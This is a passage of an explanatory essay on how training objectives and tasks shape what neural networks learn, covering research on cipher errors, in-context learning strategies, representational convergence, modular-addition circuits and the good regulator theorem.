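The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the message, and the second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a simple cipher, so the second factor would make no difference if the fit were estimated exactly. But a neural network's estimate is rarely exact. If it gives the right answer a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the wrong answer is 20 times as likely as text, then the wrong answer is more than twice as probable overall.

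McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that language models would do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They first published the idea in a 2023 preprint, *Embers of Autoregression*, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if there were 30 but only 17% if there were 29, a number that people write less often. On a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of messages that were probable sentences and 13% of those that were improbable strings of words. In one message, some names were "chanted" for security reasons, and GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed".

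They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. The cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet is often used in online forums to hide spoilers, while a shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% with any other. Given a rare shift, it once decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". The formula explains this mistake, because when a network can't determine which answer fits, its output depends only on the second factor, and famous quotations are very probable text.

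McCoy and colleagues predicted that the probability of the *input* would matter less, because networks can often handle unfamiliar inputs. It made little difference in most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out and must have seen in training.

All these predictions are about relative difficulty, so a model could still succeed at the harder tasks. They also don't specify what procedure a model will learn. Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method than GPT-4 had, although it too did especially well with a shift of 13. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system trained to model text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, so the results can't be attributed specifically to next-word prediction.

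Later work on ciphers is consistent with this. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o usually became less accurate from the first letter of its answer to the third. Its accuracy held steady only for English words with a shift of 3, the cipher Julius Caesar used, perhaps because the model had memorized that mapping. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters, for which every shift is equally plausible. Each model favoured some shifts over others, but the favoured shifts differed between models. We could have expected from the training objective that the models would favour some shifts, but not which ones.

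### Models trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem in a hidden chain before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tests. It did much better than earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

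The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens to reason about the second letters. The difference in accuracy reappeared on harder versions of other tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

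McCoy and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A model trained to predict text may tend to produce probable words whenever it writes, including in its hidden reasoning. It may also tend to follow lines of reasoning that lead to a plausible-looking answer.

o1-preview appears to be the newest reasoning model that anyone has put through these tests. Much stronger models exist now, and they may get nearly every item right. The acronyms show that near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so anyone who repeats the tests should count the reasoning tokens as well as the errors.

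### Why a network generalizes first and memorizes later

A language model can also learn a pattern from its input without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues applied rational analysis to this ability in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on mixtures of tasks. In the simplest mixture, each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball. The network receives a series of draws from one urn and has to predict the next ball.

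A *memorizing predictor* stores the contents of the training urns, works out which of them the draws probably came from, and predicts the next draw accordingly. A *generalizing predictor* allows for an urn with any proportions and relies only on the draws. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and six of the first ten draws are red. The memorizing predictor gives the 80% urn a probability of 94%, so it predicts red on the next draw with a probability of 76%. The generalizing predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count and predicts red with a probability of 7/12, or 58%. If the draws came from a new urn with 60% red balls, the generalizing predictor would be much closer to the true probability.

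When Wurgaft and colleagues used a moderate number of training urns, the networks behaved like the generalizing predictor first and like the memorizing one later. From the training objective alone, we would expect a network to memorize from the start, because all the training data come from the training urns, where the memorizing predictor almost always has the lower error.

To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a process that gradually updates the odds between the two predictors. The network's output is a weighted average of their predictions, and the weight on memorizing is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

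η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the number of training steps, L is a predictor's average error on the training data, and K is its complexity. The subscripts stand for generalizing and memorizing, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the networks' behaviour. To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and took the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor needs a list of every urn's contents, so its file grows with the number of urns.

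Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As training goes on, the memorizing predictor's lower error counts for more, until it outweighs the extra complexity. For illustration, let α be 0.5, the error term 0.1√N and the complexity term 10. The weight on memorizing is then below 1% after 2,500 steps, 50% after 10,000 and above 99% after 22,500. Doubling the complexity term to 20 moves the halfway point to 40,000 steps, four times as late. Adding urns raises the complexity term and makes the two predictors' errors more alike, so the switch should come disproportionately later. The experiments largely confirmed this.

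Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to part of their results and predicted the rest without looking at the networks' weights. In a task where the network had to infer a linear equation from examples, their formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the network's outputs. The fit was similarly close for the urns. The formula has only three adjustable numbers and makes many predictions, so its flexibility is unlikely to explain the close fit.

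However, nothing in the urn task favours short programs over long ones. The preference for simplicity is an assumption about the learner. Wurgaft and colleagues took it from earlier research on neural networks and found that their formula needed it. Its strength also varied between networks, and wider networks had a lower β and memorized more. As in resource-rational analysis of people, we can predict behaviour from the problem only after adding a penalty, and the size of that penalty depends on the mechanism. Wurgaft and colleagues also concede that compressed file size may be a poor guide to how hard a predictor is to build inside a transformer.

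### What the circuits add

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the mechanism in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before it. As with the urns, a network could memorize the training chains or generalize to new ones. It could do either using the frequencies of single states or of pairs, which makes four strategies.

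Many of their results agree with the analysis of the task. As training went on, the networks' outputs came close to those of one Bayesian predictor after another, and with a moderate number of chains the networks again generalized before they memorized. Each strategy had its own circuit. Networks that generalized from pairs used an *induction head*, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. Networks that memorized pairs condensed the sequence into a set of numbers that identified the chain. When Gibson and colleagues copied these numbers from a sequence made by one chain into the network while it processed a sequence from another, its predictions changed to match the first chain.

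Nothing in the task suggests that training would turn out differently above and below about 94 chains. With fewer, the networks went straight to memorizing and never learned to generalize from pairs. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between circuits, where the circuit that predicts better early on receives more of the later learning. They trained 64 networks on 94 chains with different random seeds. Some soon learned to generalize from pairs, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the number of chains at which the change occurred, even though the architecture and the objective stayed the same.

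The fitted parameters in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can account for the average speed of learning. But the formula gives a single value for each combination of training amount and number of tasks, so it can't predict that similar networks will split into two groups.

Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains, their networks would never memorize, however long they trained. The formula also allows for generalization that lasts indefinitely, because the two predictors hardly differ when there are enough tasks, but Gibson and colleagues point instead to a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that produces the predictions lowered this limit tenfold.

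The simplified circuit could also generalize without an induction head if it had enough capacity and trained on enough chains. Two different mechanisms can therefore give nearly the same predictions. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to disable a circuit, as with the two devices for finding edges.

### A trained model is not a theory of its task

McCoy and colleagues used language models to test a theory, but some researchers who study human reading come closer to using a language model as the theory. According to surprisal theory, people take longer to read a word the less predictable it is. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is also the measure of a language model's error in training. Researchers often take these probabilities from whichever model best fits their reading times. Many describe surprisal theory as a computational-level explanation.

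Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that probabilities from a trained model can't play this role. They compared three small models on sentences that people had been asked to complete. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92, but the models reached them differently. In Pythia, the probabilities of likely words rose gradually from layer to layer, and the early layers favoured strings of brackets and punctuation. In GPT-2, the early layers already favoured common words, and the probabilities changed sharply at the end. The third model, RoBERTa, was trained on a different task, filling in missing words from the text on both sides.

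A computational-level claim allows for any mechanism that solves the task, so it is compatible with the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia. The training objective may still constrain what a model represents. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* shows that the internal representations of next-word predictors correspond to the information in the text so far that helps predict the rest. For the urns, a count of each type of ball is enough.

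Buxó-Lugo and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a model's probabilities don't explain what makes a word predictable or what readers know about their language. Their example is a set of reading times, cited in over 120 papers, whose original release attached the times to the wrong words, one position off. Researchers nonetheless reported successful surprisal analyses of these data. A measure that fits misaligned times well can't reveal much about how people process each word.

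This objection mostly doesn't apply to McCoy and colleagues, because they derived their predictions from the objective and the training text. However, they used one trained model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable their test sentences were. That seems harmless when one of the sentences is as clearly improbable as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", but it could matter when the sentences being compared are closer in probability.

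### When reward training follows prediction

Developers also train models to follow instructions. McCoy and colleagues left this training out of their original analysis because it is much shorter than pre-training, and they guessed that it has less influence. But o1's improvement on rare tasks suggests that length is a weak guide to influence. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimization a model has undergone.

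For one common form of reward training, there is an exact formula for how the old and new objectives combine. Developers reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. The policy that best balances the two is

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × exp(reward/λ)

where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and λ is 0.2. If the correct answer had a probability of 10% before this training, it now has 94%. If it had 0.1%, it now has only 13%. The old probabilities act like a Bayesian prior, so even perfect training on this combined objective would leave the model better at giving probable answers.

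OpenAI has kept the details of o1's training private and may not have used this penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes o1's reward as depending only on the quality of the final answer. If so, the ideal policy would always give the correct answer, however improbable, and the remaining errors on improbable messages would mean that training hadn't reached that ideal.

People sometimes call a model a next-word predictor even after reward training. That describes how it produces text, but it can be misleading about what training shaped it to do. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* establishes a one-to-one correspondence between next-token predictors and the class of models that includes the best policy in this kind of training. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore, in principle, represent the best solution to a problem about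 whole answers. (Whether reward training makes a model seek reward for its own sake is a separate question.)

Even a full list of objectives may not be enough to predict which abilities a model will gain. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that researchers have failed to predict many abilities from the objective, training data and architecture. One example is GPT-4's success on tests of whether someone holds a false belief. McCoy and colleagues made more modest predictions, about which questions would be harder for a model.

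The order of training also affects a model's behaviour. The errors o1 makes on ciphers still seem to reflect the text it probably trained on first, and nobody could have predicted them from its later rewards alone. McCoy and colleagues compare language models to humans in this respect, since biologists partly attribute human back pain to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. In Fisher's argument, by contrast, a population reaches the same sex ratio almost wherever it starts.

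## Neural networks trained separately: do they reach the same solution?

GPT-2 and Pythia, two of the models that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared, give similar next-word probabilities but reach them differently from layer to layer. Many researchers still believe that separately trained networks learn to encode the same data in similar ways, which they call representational convergence. If they are right, a problem can fix part of the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

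Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained several networks and tried to match up their neurons. A neuron that responds to vertical edges may be the 12th in one network and the 300th in another, or its function may be spread across several neurons, so they tried matching neurons one to one, one to several, and group to group. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) summarises the results as showing that image classifiers reliably learned edge detectors in their early layers, while features closer to the meaning of an image sometimes differed.

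### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much bolder claim that as networks improve, they converge on one shared representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their training data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same events, so a network trained on either might recover those events.

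A network turns each photo or sentence into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The dimensions mean different things in different networks, so Huh and colleagues compared which points were near each other rather than the numbers themselves. They gave photos to a vision model and the photos' captions to a language model, then found each item's nearest neighbours in both spaces. For example, if three of the ten photos nearest a beagle photo have captions among the ten nearest the beagle's caption, the overlap is 0.3. The score for the two models is the average overlap over all items.

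Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and dataset. The models that did well on a wide range of tasks largely agreed on which images were similar, while weak models varied more. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, even though they had learned only from text. But agreement between the language and vision models reached only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

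They suggested three causes of convergence:

- **More tasks.** Each task rules out some representations. A network that only tells cats from dogs can ignore the background, but one that also has to say whether the photo was taken indoors cannot.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation, large networks can get close to it, while two small ones may fall short in different ways.
- **A bias towards simplicity.** A large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones.

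Only the argument from tasks depends on the problem alone. Capacity and a bias towards simplicity are properties of the learner, as is the complexity penalty that Wurgaft and colleagues had to add to their formula.

For one kind of training, Huh and colleagues could work out where networks should converge. Contrastive training teaches a network to tell pairs of items that occur together from pairs chosen at random. In the best solution, the similarity of items a and b equals, up to a constant,

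log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If two words each appear in 1% of passages and appear together in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, and the formula gives log 10, or about 2.3. Now suppose that every event in the world had exactly one photo and exactly one description. The probabilities would be the same for photos and descriptions, so the best representation of each would have the same similarities. (Theorems on what a competent agent must encode reach a related conclusion by another route.)

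Real captions leave a lot out, and an image can't fully convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that the argument holds strictly only when no information is lost. They varied the length of captions and found that language models agreed more with vision models when the captions were more detailed, as the argument implies. They also limited the hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks, since a program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

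### How much agreement is chance?

Unrelated networks can score as similar by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that this chance agreement grows with the size of the networks for many popular measures. The hypothesis holds that networks become more alike as they grow, so some of the measured increase in similarity may be due to chance.

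For overlap of nearest neighbours, the chance score is easy to calculate. Suppose there are n = 1,001 photos and we look at the k = 10 nearest neighbours of each. If the two networks have nothing in common, the photo's neighbours and the caption's neighbours are two unrelated selections of ten from the other 1,000 items. Each item in one selection has a 1% chance of being in the other. The expected score is therefore

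k/(n − 1) = 10/1,000 = 0.01

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula, so wider networks gain no advantage.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), by contrast, compares the similarities of all pairs of items, near and far. If the networks output random vectors of d numbers for each of n items, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, networks that are 256 numbers wide score about 0.2 and networks that are 4,096 wide score about 0.8, even though their outputs are unrelated.

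Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. If each comparison independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a misleadingly high score, the 12-layer pair would have a 13% chance of producing at least one such score, and the 48-layer pair a 90% chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

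Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right photos. They then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they took the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed as the new zero:

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

They counted anything below the threshold as zero. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

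Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 photos and captions. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in the score with model size. Other measures of global structure also lost most of their trend. For overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Video models showed the same pattern, although only the larger ones agreed strongly with language models.

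The agreement that survives the correction is about which items are near each other, not how near they are. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. Two models may both place the beagle next to the same foxhound, but one may put them much closer together than the other does. Gröger and colleagues call their conclusion the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say that it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. That is a little generous to the Platonic hypothesis, because a shared model of reality should include how similar things are, and they found little evidence of agreement on that.

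### Later disagreements about what converges

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Overlap of neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues therefore devised a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all n photos into a single web using links with the smallest possible total length, and does the same for the captions. The score is the share of the photo web's n − 1 links that also appear in the captions' web. Chance agreement is about 2/n, or 0.2% for 1,000 photos.

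After the same correction for chance, agreement between the webs was still robust and generally grew with the models' ability. You and colleagues then gave less credit for links whose lengths differed, using the weight

exp(−|log(length in X) − log(length in Y)| / τ)

Here X and Y are the two representations, with their distances put on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 1, a link twice as long in one web as in the other still gets half credit, while at τ = 0.01 a 1% difference in length cuts the credit to 37%. As the test became stricter, agreement fell and its trend with ability flattened, for both neighbours and webs.

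The conflict is therefore about scale. Gröger and colleagues think that only local relations converge, while You and colleagues find that the links connecting the whole collection converge too. But the shortest web always includes the link between each photo and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it, so some of the agreement between webs must be about near neighbours. The links that join separate clusters are a better test of global structure.

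*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes evidence for a stronger form of agreement. Researchers have translated one model's representations into another's using only the shape of each collection of points, with no matched pairs, and this paper extends the idea to recordings from human brains. Such translation would be surprising if the models' representations matched only within small neighbourhoods. However, neighbourhoods overlap, so a complete list of which points are near each other can reveal much of the larger layout.

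Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why models can agree on which items are neighbours even when they disagree on distances. They treat a representation as a sum of attributes, each with its own direction and strength, plus noise. A photo of a dog on grass has the attributes "dog" and "grass" in any good model, so its neighbours will be other photos with those attributes. One model may give "dog" much more weight than another, which changes the distances.

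To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. The rewritten versions often agreed more between models than the originals did. Representations of common words also agreed more than those of rare ones, and the noise seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise.

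Bangachev and colleagues dispute Gröger and colleagues' account of width. In a wider network, the directions for different attributes can be closer to perpendicular and so interfere less, which could make wide networks really more alike. They also doubt that calculations about random vectors carry over to trained networks, whose vectors are far from random. That doubt is fair, but it doesn't undermine the shuffling test, which leaves each network's vectors unchanged and only breaks the link between photos and captions. If width produced real agreement on a global measure, some of it should have survived the correction.

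### Task, data or architecture?

Networks can also converge because people built them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Many models also learn from largely the same internet data. Even the data for a vision model and a language model have a common source, since people chose what to photograph and what to write about. To show that the task causes convergence, researchers would have to keep the task fixed while varying the data and architecture.

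Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, using world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. They gave the models the same task, data and predictor design, but fed each predictor images processed by a different vision network. The vision networks were fixed, and all were transformers except one ResNet, an older design that scans an image with small filters.

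Predictors that received their input from transformers generally became more alike during training. Agreement between predictors usually started lower than agreement between the vision networks and then recovered, so the predictors hadn't simply inherited their similarity. The predictor with the ResNet stayed different. It was also worse at most of the tasks, but that can't fully explain the difference. In a maze task it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based models, and its neighbours still agreed least with those of the reference model. In these experiments, a shared task wasn't enough to overcome a difference in architecture.

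Brains would make a better test, because their architecture differs far more. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies, most of which measured how well a language model's activity predicts a person's brain activity for the same text or speech. Larger models usually predicted it better. But when one of the studies, by Lin and colleagues, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Width may be as misleading here as it was for CKA. Language models also learn from text that human brains produced, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the task from the data either.

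Even if the task does cause networks to converge, Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think this wouldn't show that the networks represent reality. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a brain state that dogs normally trigger but that a horse in bad light sometimes triggers too. We can't determine from correlation alone whether this state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is always right. Two networks that shared such a state would agree perfectly, but we still wouldn't know what it represents. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the network uses the state, which requires looking at the network's mechanism.

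### Addition on a clock

Researchers can do this much more thoroughly for a small task. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12. The task has one correct answer for every pair of numbers, and photographers' choices or the contents of the internet can't explain what a network learns from it.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized these pairs but did badly on the rest, and it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. It happened only when training included regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, so fitting the training pairs was not enough to produce it.

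By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, which it stores as a sine and a cosine. It does this for several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds, or frequencies.
2. It combines the positions of a and b to get the position of a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
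3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w depends on the frequency. This is highest when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from all the circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

A single circle would give the right answer, but by a tiny margin. With a modulus of 113 and the slowest frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. The network mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights on these five, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.0. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies improved performance slightly.

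Quite different networks learn the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise) trained to add numbers shown as pictures. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) traces the circles to the rules of addition itself. Order and grouping don't affect the sum, as in Marr's shopping example, and a network that follows these rules should arrange its numbers in a regular closed loop. However, the proof assumes that the numbers lie along some continuous loop, so it explains why the loop is regular better than why there is a loop at all.

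### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can use the circles in different ways. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock. It has to multiply the sines and cosines of the two numbers, which a transformer can do with attention, the part that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to treat all positions equally, the network instead averaged the two numbers' points on the circle. They called this method the pizza because it uses the inside of the circle.

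On a 12-hour dial, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both equal 1. The point halfway between 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15°, and the point halfway between 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though their sums differ. The two formulas for the score of an answer c reflect this:

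clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats this factor as what distinguishes the two algorithms. A pizza network compensates for this weakness by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one of their pizza networks with a single circle, it got 33% of sums right. With three circles it got 91%, while a clock network with three circles got 100%.

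Zhong and colleagues could switch a network from one method to the other by gradually strengthening its attention. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the clock. Many runs produced neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged their numbers in nearly perfect circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

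### One algorithm after all?

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

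A neuron whose activation follows a wave can detect something like a remainder. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds to numbers that leave certain remainders when divided by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron responds to numbers that are nearly a multiple of 6 apart. One such neuron alone leaves many possible answers, but neurons with other frequencies rule out the wrong ones.

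This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in clocks, pizzas and multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks without attention). But they found that perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the numbers learn every possible frequency, 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding another layer or a trainable encoding cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

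Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined whole groups of neurons together in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, both networks arranged the pairs of numbers in the same flat disc, as expected of a pizza network. The researchers concluded that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Perceptrons that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding their encodings first, arranged the pairs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

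Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how finely we describe them:

| What we compare | Are clock and pizza networks the same? |
|---|---|
| Their answers | Yes, like all networks that add correctly |
| Their general strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The shape their first-layer neurons form | Yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, though some perceptrons differ |
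| How much the score depends on a − b | No, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Which frequencies they use | Not in general, since these can vary between training runs |

McCracken and colleagues describe their shared algorithm as a solution at Marr's computational level, but it seems better understood as a coarse description at the algorithmic level. The problem is to add two numbers with a given modulus, and approximating remainders is one way to do it. A cash register could also work with remainders, and the shoppers' expectations would neither require nor forbid it.

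Any group of networks will match if the description is coarse enough, so a match is interesting only if the description still predicts something. McCracken and colleagues' description predicts how many frequencies a network will need. To predict which sums a network will get wrong after losing two of its circles, we also need to know whether the network behaves more like a clock or a pizza. Researchers who study neural networks have no calculation like the one physicists use for critical points, so they have to find the right level of detail by trying several.

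The choice of mathematical tools also affects whether networks appear to use the same algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular *multiplication* do addition on a circle too. Researchers had analyzed them with a tool suited to addition, which made the networks seem to use all frequencies at once, and took this as a sign of a different and messier algorithm. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 if we ignore multiples of 7: for example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5, the correct answer. When we relabel the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain.

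### The same output, organised differently

Some researchers doubt that training reliably finds tidy solutions like these. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) criticise the belief that representations improve as networks grow. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A network may handle one idea in several disconnected places (fracture), and each fragment may interfere with unrelated behaviour (entanglement).

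Two networks could draw the same symmetrical face in different ways. One uses a single number to set the width of both eyes, while the other works out each eye separately. The drawings are identical, so nobody could tell from them which network was which. But changing one weight might widen both eyes in the first network's drawing and make the face lopsided in the second's. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. The two devices for finding edges, one with inhibitory connections and one without, differed in the same way.

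If Kumar and colleagues are right, good performance on a task is weak evidence about how a network will respond to changes in its weights. Further training also changes the weights, so two networks that behave alike now could respond differently to the same further training.

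## World models: what any competent general agent must encode

A theorem can cover every agent that performs well enough, including agents nobody has built, while comparing trained networks can show only what those networks have in common. According to several theorems, a competent agent must encode a world model, meaning an estimate of how its surroundings respond to its actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite, that the world is its own best model and an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can do without another.

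### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early argument for world models comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a regulator that responds to a system and so influences an outcome, as a thermostat responds to the weather and so influences the temperature of a room. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is lower when the outcomes are less spread out.

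Suppose the weather has three equally likely states, and in two of them the thermostat always brings the room to 20 °C. In the third, a coin toss determines whether it heats the room to 20 °C or does nothing, leaving it at 15 °C. The room is then at 20 °C with probability 5/6, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the thermostat always heats in the third state, the entropy falls to zero. A coin toss either makes the outcome less predictable than it could be or, if it doesn't affect the outcome, adds needless complexity. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that a successful and efficient brain must model its environment.

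This is a very weak sense of "model". In a perfectly insulated room, the best thermostat does nothing whatever the weather, and under the theorem that would count as a model of the weather. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, objects to counting regulators that always act the same way as models. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, said that Conant and Ashby's might be "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby also assumed that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to infer.

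Wentworth mainly argues that a regulator can behave exactly as if it worked out the state of the system and then chose an action, without doing so internally. To get a real internal model, Wentworth added the conditions that the regulator receives some evidence, has to store what it will need, and only later learns which task it faces.

For example, suppose someone sees clues about whether a ring is in box A or box B, and can write one short note before forgetting them. If they will only have to pick the likelier box, they can just write down its letter. But if they might have to decide whether to take any bet on where the ring is, they need to write down the probability that it is in A. Paying 65p for a ticket that returns £1 if the ring is in A is a good deal if that probability is 70%, and a bad one if it is 60%. Wentworth proved that if the possible tasks are varied enough and the regulator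 stores as little as it can, what it stores must be equivalent to the probability of each state given the evidence. That is a model in a much fuller sense, but the condition on storage is an assumption about the mechanism.

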